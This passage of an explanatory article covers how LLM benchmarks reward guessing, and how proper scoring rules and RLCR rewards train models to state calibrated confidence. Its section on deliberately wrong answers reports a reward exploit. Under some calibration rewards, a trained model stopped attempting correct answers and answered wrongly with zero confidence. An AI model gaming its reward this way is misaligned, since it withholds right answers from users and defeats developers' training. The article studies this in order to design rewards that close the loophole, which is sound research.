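Test designers have used such penalties for a long time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose also telling the model what a wrong answer costs, which they call an "open rubric". They show what accuracy hides by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is the score when a wrong answer costs one point:

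| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. The last row suggests that GPT-5-mini had been declining the right questions. When the prompt encouraged guessing, it answered about another 62% of the test but gained only 6 percentage points of accuracy. It was therefore correct on roughly one in ten of the questions it had skipped, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

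Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers twice, compares its answers, and replies "I don't know" if they disagree. These are the scores without and with the safeguard:

| Model | Accuracy | Errors cost 1, model not told | Errors cost 1, model told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
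| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers accuracy for every model but raises every score that penalises errors. The middle column shows that the penalty makes the safeguard worthwhile even when the model isn't told about it. Without the safeguard, all four models scored higher when they were told the penalty. They still answered too often when an error lost them 3 or 9 points. At those penalties, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. All four have successors, which may do better.

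Kalai and colleagues admit that real users rarely say how serious an error would be. A model that behaves well under an open rubric may therefore still guess too much in ordinary conversation.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for "I don't know". Even on WildBench, an AI judge following the instructions might give that reply 3 or 4 out of 10 and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

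Some newer tests penalise errors more than abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) does so explicitly to discourage guessing. It has 6,000 questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and The Decoder reports that a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. Refusals neither gain nor lose points, so a model that declines every question scores 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" with the same point values, according to Kalai and colleagues. Both set the confidence threshold for answering, t, at 0.5, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right still gains 0.2 points on average. That threshold may be too low for a question about drug doses.

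*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) rescored 12 benchmarks using the probabilities a model assigns to all the answer choices, including abstention. On half of the benchmarks, all six models tested had negative scores.

Results on these tests can look very different depending on which figure a developer quotes. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. A model can lower this rate by declining more questions, so readers also need the number of right answers to interpret it.

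These scoring systems classify responses only as right answers, wrong answers or abstentions. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou" would normally count as wrong and receive the same penalty as "It's Nouadhibou". Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to handle phrases such as "I would guess", but their method doesn't.

### Scoring a stated probability

Stated confidence makes finer distinctions possible. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

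p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only (q − p)² depends on what the assistant states, and it is smallest when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome is essential, because penalizing the plain difference would reward exaggeration. An assistant that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% confidence, but only 0.40 for stating 100%. PPO-C, which uses a reward model's ratings instead of verified answers, has the same flaw.

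Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, with a penalty of −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It penalizes confident errors much more severely, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 1. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already written. Its reward is a version of the logarithmic score with a capped penalty, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025).

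### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

A proper scoring rule can favor deliberately wrong answers if training affects the answers as well as the confidence. Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of naming the capital of Mauritania correctly, and its reward is the negative of the Brier score. If it gives its best answer with 60% confidence, its average reward is −0.24. If it answers "Paris" with 0% confidence, its reward is 0, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the confidence reflects that.

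ECE has the same loophole. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that got every question wrong would have no calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time.

Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer. They call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has probability p of being right and the assistant states that probability, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The 60% attempt now earns 0.36 on average, and the deliberate error still earns 0. Because p² rises with p, an assistant does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

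The extra point has to be large enough compared with the calibration penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Tan, Lin and colleagues, compares several combinations. The expected rewards below follow from their formulas:

| Reward | Honest attempt with a 60% chance | When a deliberate error pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Brier term only | −0.24 | Whenever the assistant is unsure |
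| One point + Brier term (RLCR) | 0.36 | Never |
| One point + twice the Brier term | 0.12 | Below a 50% chance |
| One point + logarithmic term | −0.07 | Below about a 65% chance |

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with each of these rewards to see whether a model would find the exploit. They used four datasets, and these are the accuracies on two of them. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about several paragraphs of text, some of which the researchers removed, and DeepMath contains difficult maths problems:

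| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy / medium / hard | DeepMath, easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% / 42.5% / 21.0% | 53.1% / 39.4% / 41.9% |
| One point + Brier term (RLCR) | 63.2% / 41.8% / 20.3% | 51.1% / 38.0% / 39.8% |
| One point + twice the Brier term | 53.0% / 23.2% / 9.6% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| One point + logarithmic term | 20.2% / 6.2% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Brier term only | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

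The zeros are rounded, but the model had essentially stopped attempting correct answers. Doubling the Brier term cut accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern for a model that stops attempting questions it is unlikely to get right. On BigMath, a third dataset, the same reward did almost no harm, so a developer who tested only there would have missed the problem.

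When using the exploit, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a user would prefer to an invented answer. Training still counts these replies as wrong, because the reward depends only on whether the reply matches the correct answer. Users would lose many right answers, including almost half of those to medium questions on HotpotQA-Modified.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the quiz with a penalty for errors. Stating 60% is like agreeing to answer in every version of the quiz where t is below 0.6 and declining in the others. Averaging the scores over all values of t, each with a weight of 2(1 − t), gives exactly the RLCR reward. Other weights change which mistakes are penalized most. Under RLCR, stating either 80% or 40% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right lowers the average reward by 0.04. With equal weights, stating 80% lowers it by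 about 0.08 and stating 40% still lowers it by about 0.04, which suits a developer who worries more about overconfidence.

That version should also be safe from deliberate errors, but its accuracy on DeepMath was only 33% on easy problems, 23% on medium ones and 29% on hard ones. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies of the safe rewards as largely similar to those from training for correctness alone, which is true of most of them but not this one. The theory describes the best a model could do under each reward, and training may not reach that level.

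### What training with RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two that contained the evidence. They compared RLCR with training for correctness alone, and with a separate classifier that had learned to predict when the correctness-trained model was right. The six other tests cover trivia, maths, science and common sense:

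| Method | HotpotQA, accuracy / AUC / ECE | Six other tests, accuracy / AUC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% / 0.54 / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a classifier | 63.0% / 0.66 / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.58 / 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

After training for correctness alone, accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) add up to about 100% in both columns, so the model's stated confidence was near 100% for almost every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the classifier, which needs a second large model.

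The improvement carried over only partly to other tests. The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 was less than half of what correctness training produced, but it means the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, too much to be a reliable guide to its accuracy. HotpotQA may also make it unusually easy to learn when to be uncertain, because the model can check whether the paragraphs contain the evidence it needs. It can't do this when it has to rely on imperfect recall of a fact.

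Maths training gave a less favourable result. RLCR matched the accuracy of correctness training on maths problems (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, its accuracy was 1.6 points lower than the 52.5% for correctness training. Damani and colleagues also tried showing the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before RLCR. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%.

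Most of the benefit seems to come from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its doubts, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis. Omitting the analysis also cut its replies from 249 tokens to 113.

Calibrated confidence can help a model choose between its own answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each vote by the stated confidence, which was more accurate than a simple majority vote. But outside HotpotQA, the model's confidences in contradictory answers still added up to more than 100%.

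*RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer. Tan and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that attaches a confidence score to every sentence of a longer reply and rewards each score according to whether a judge finds the sentence correct. Sentence-level scores would be more useful for most real answers, because a single score for a long reply doesn't show readers which statements to check.

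### From numbers to ordinary language

Few people ask an assistant to rate its confidence as a number, so this training is of limited use unless it also affects the wording of answers. One solution, used in *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), is to add a listener, usually another language model, that reads the answer and infers how confident the speaker is. As Damani and colleagues describe it, the speaker's reward depends on the confidence the listener infers, so the speaker does best when it convinces the listener only of its right answers. Tan and colleagues report that this training also encouraged the model to abstain when unsure.

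The trivia game that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues ran can show how a listener gives each phrase a value. Suppose, as a simplification, that a listener's inferred confidence equals the share of players who relied on each opening. We can then put that figure into the Brier score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Opening | Inferred confidence | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% | 0.55 |
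| "I think it's" | 44% | 0.27 |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% | 0.24 |
| Plain statement | 86% | 0.31 |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% | 0.32 |

"I'm fairly certain it's" is the best choice here. The plain statement would mislead the listener, and the strong hedge would mislead them more. If the answer had a 90% chance of being right, the plain statement would be better than "I'm fairly certain it's". This reward needs no rule about whether hedging is good or what probability "maybe" stands for, because the listener's reaction determines both.

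The result depends on how closely the listener resembles real readers. In the experiment by Rathi and colleagues, people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English, so an assistant trained with an English-speaking listener might sound too sure to Japanese readers. A listener that already has the answer is also unsuitable, since it may ignore the wording. And if the speaker and listener train together for long enough, they could come to use phrases differently from how people do.

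A more direct method is to estimate the confidence first and then write a reply to match. According to Damani and colleagues, Mielke and colleagues (2022) did this, using a separate probe to make the estimate. The method doesn't show what each phrase means to readers, but a developer could find out with a survey like the trivia game.

### Answers that nobody can check

All of these rewards depend on knowing whether the answer is right. Tan and colleagues limit their analysis to questions with a single answer that is either completely right or completely wrong, and warn that grading errors can affect the confidence a model learns. For example, if a grader rejects one in ten right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time will be marked right only 72% of the time, and under RLCR it should learn to state 72% confidence.

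Using an AI judge as the grader could bring back the bias against hedging. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted fewer right answers when they were hedged, even with the reference in its prompt. If a judge like this awarded the point for correctness, an assistant that hedged a right answer would be less likely to get it. Damani and colleagues avoided the problem on HotpotQA by checking whether the text of the answer exactly matched the reference. But exact matching works only for very short answers and can reject a right one for its phrasing.

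Developers use preference ratings most for requests that have no answer key, such as advice, summaries and essays. For these, PPO-M and PPO-C can still adjust confidence, but they rely on raters or a reward model to judge which answers are good. Developers could also train on questions with known answers and hope that the assistant becomes equally careful elsewhere. Damani and colleagues' six other tests give some support for this, but all of them had answer keys too. They can't show whether a model that learned to doubt its trivia answers would also sound less sure when it advises someone to leave a job.
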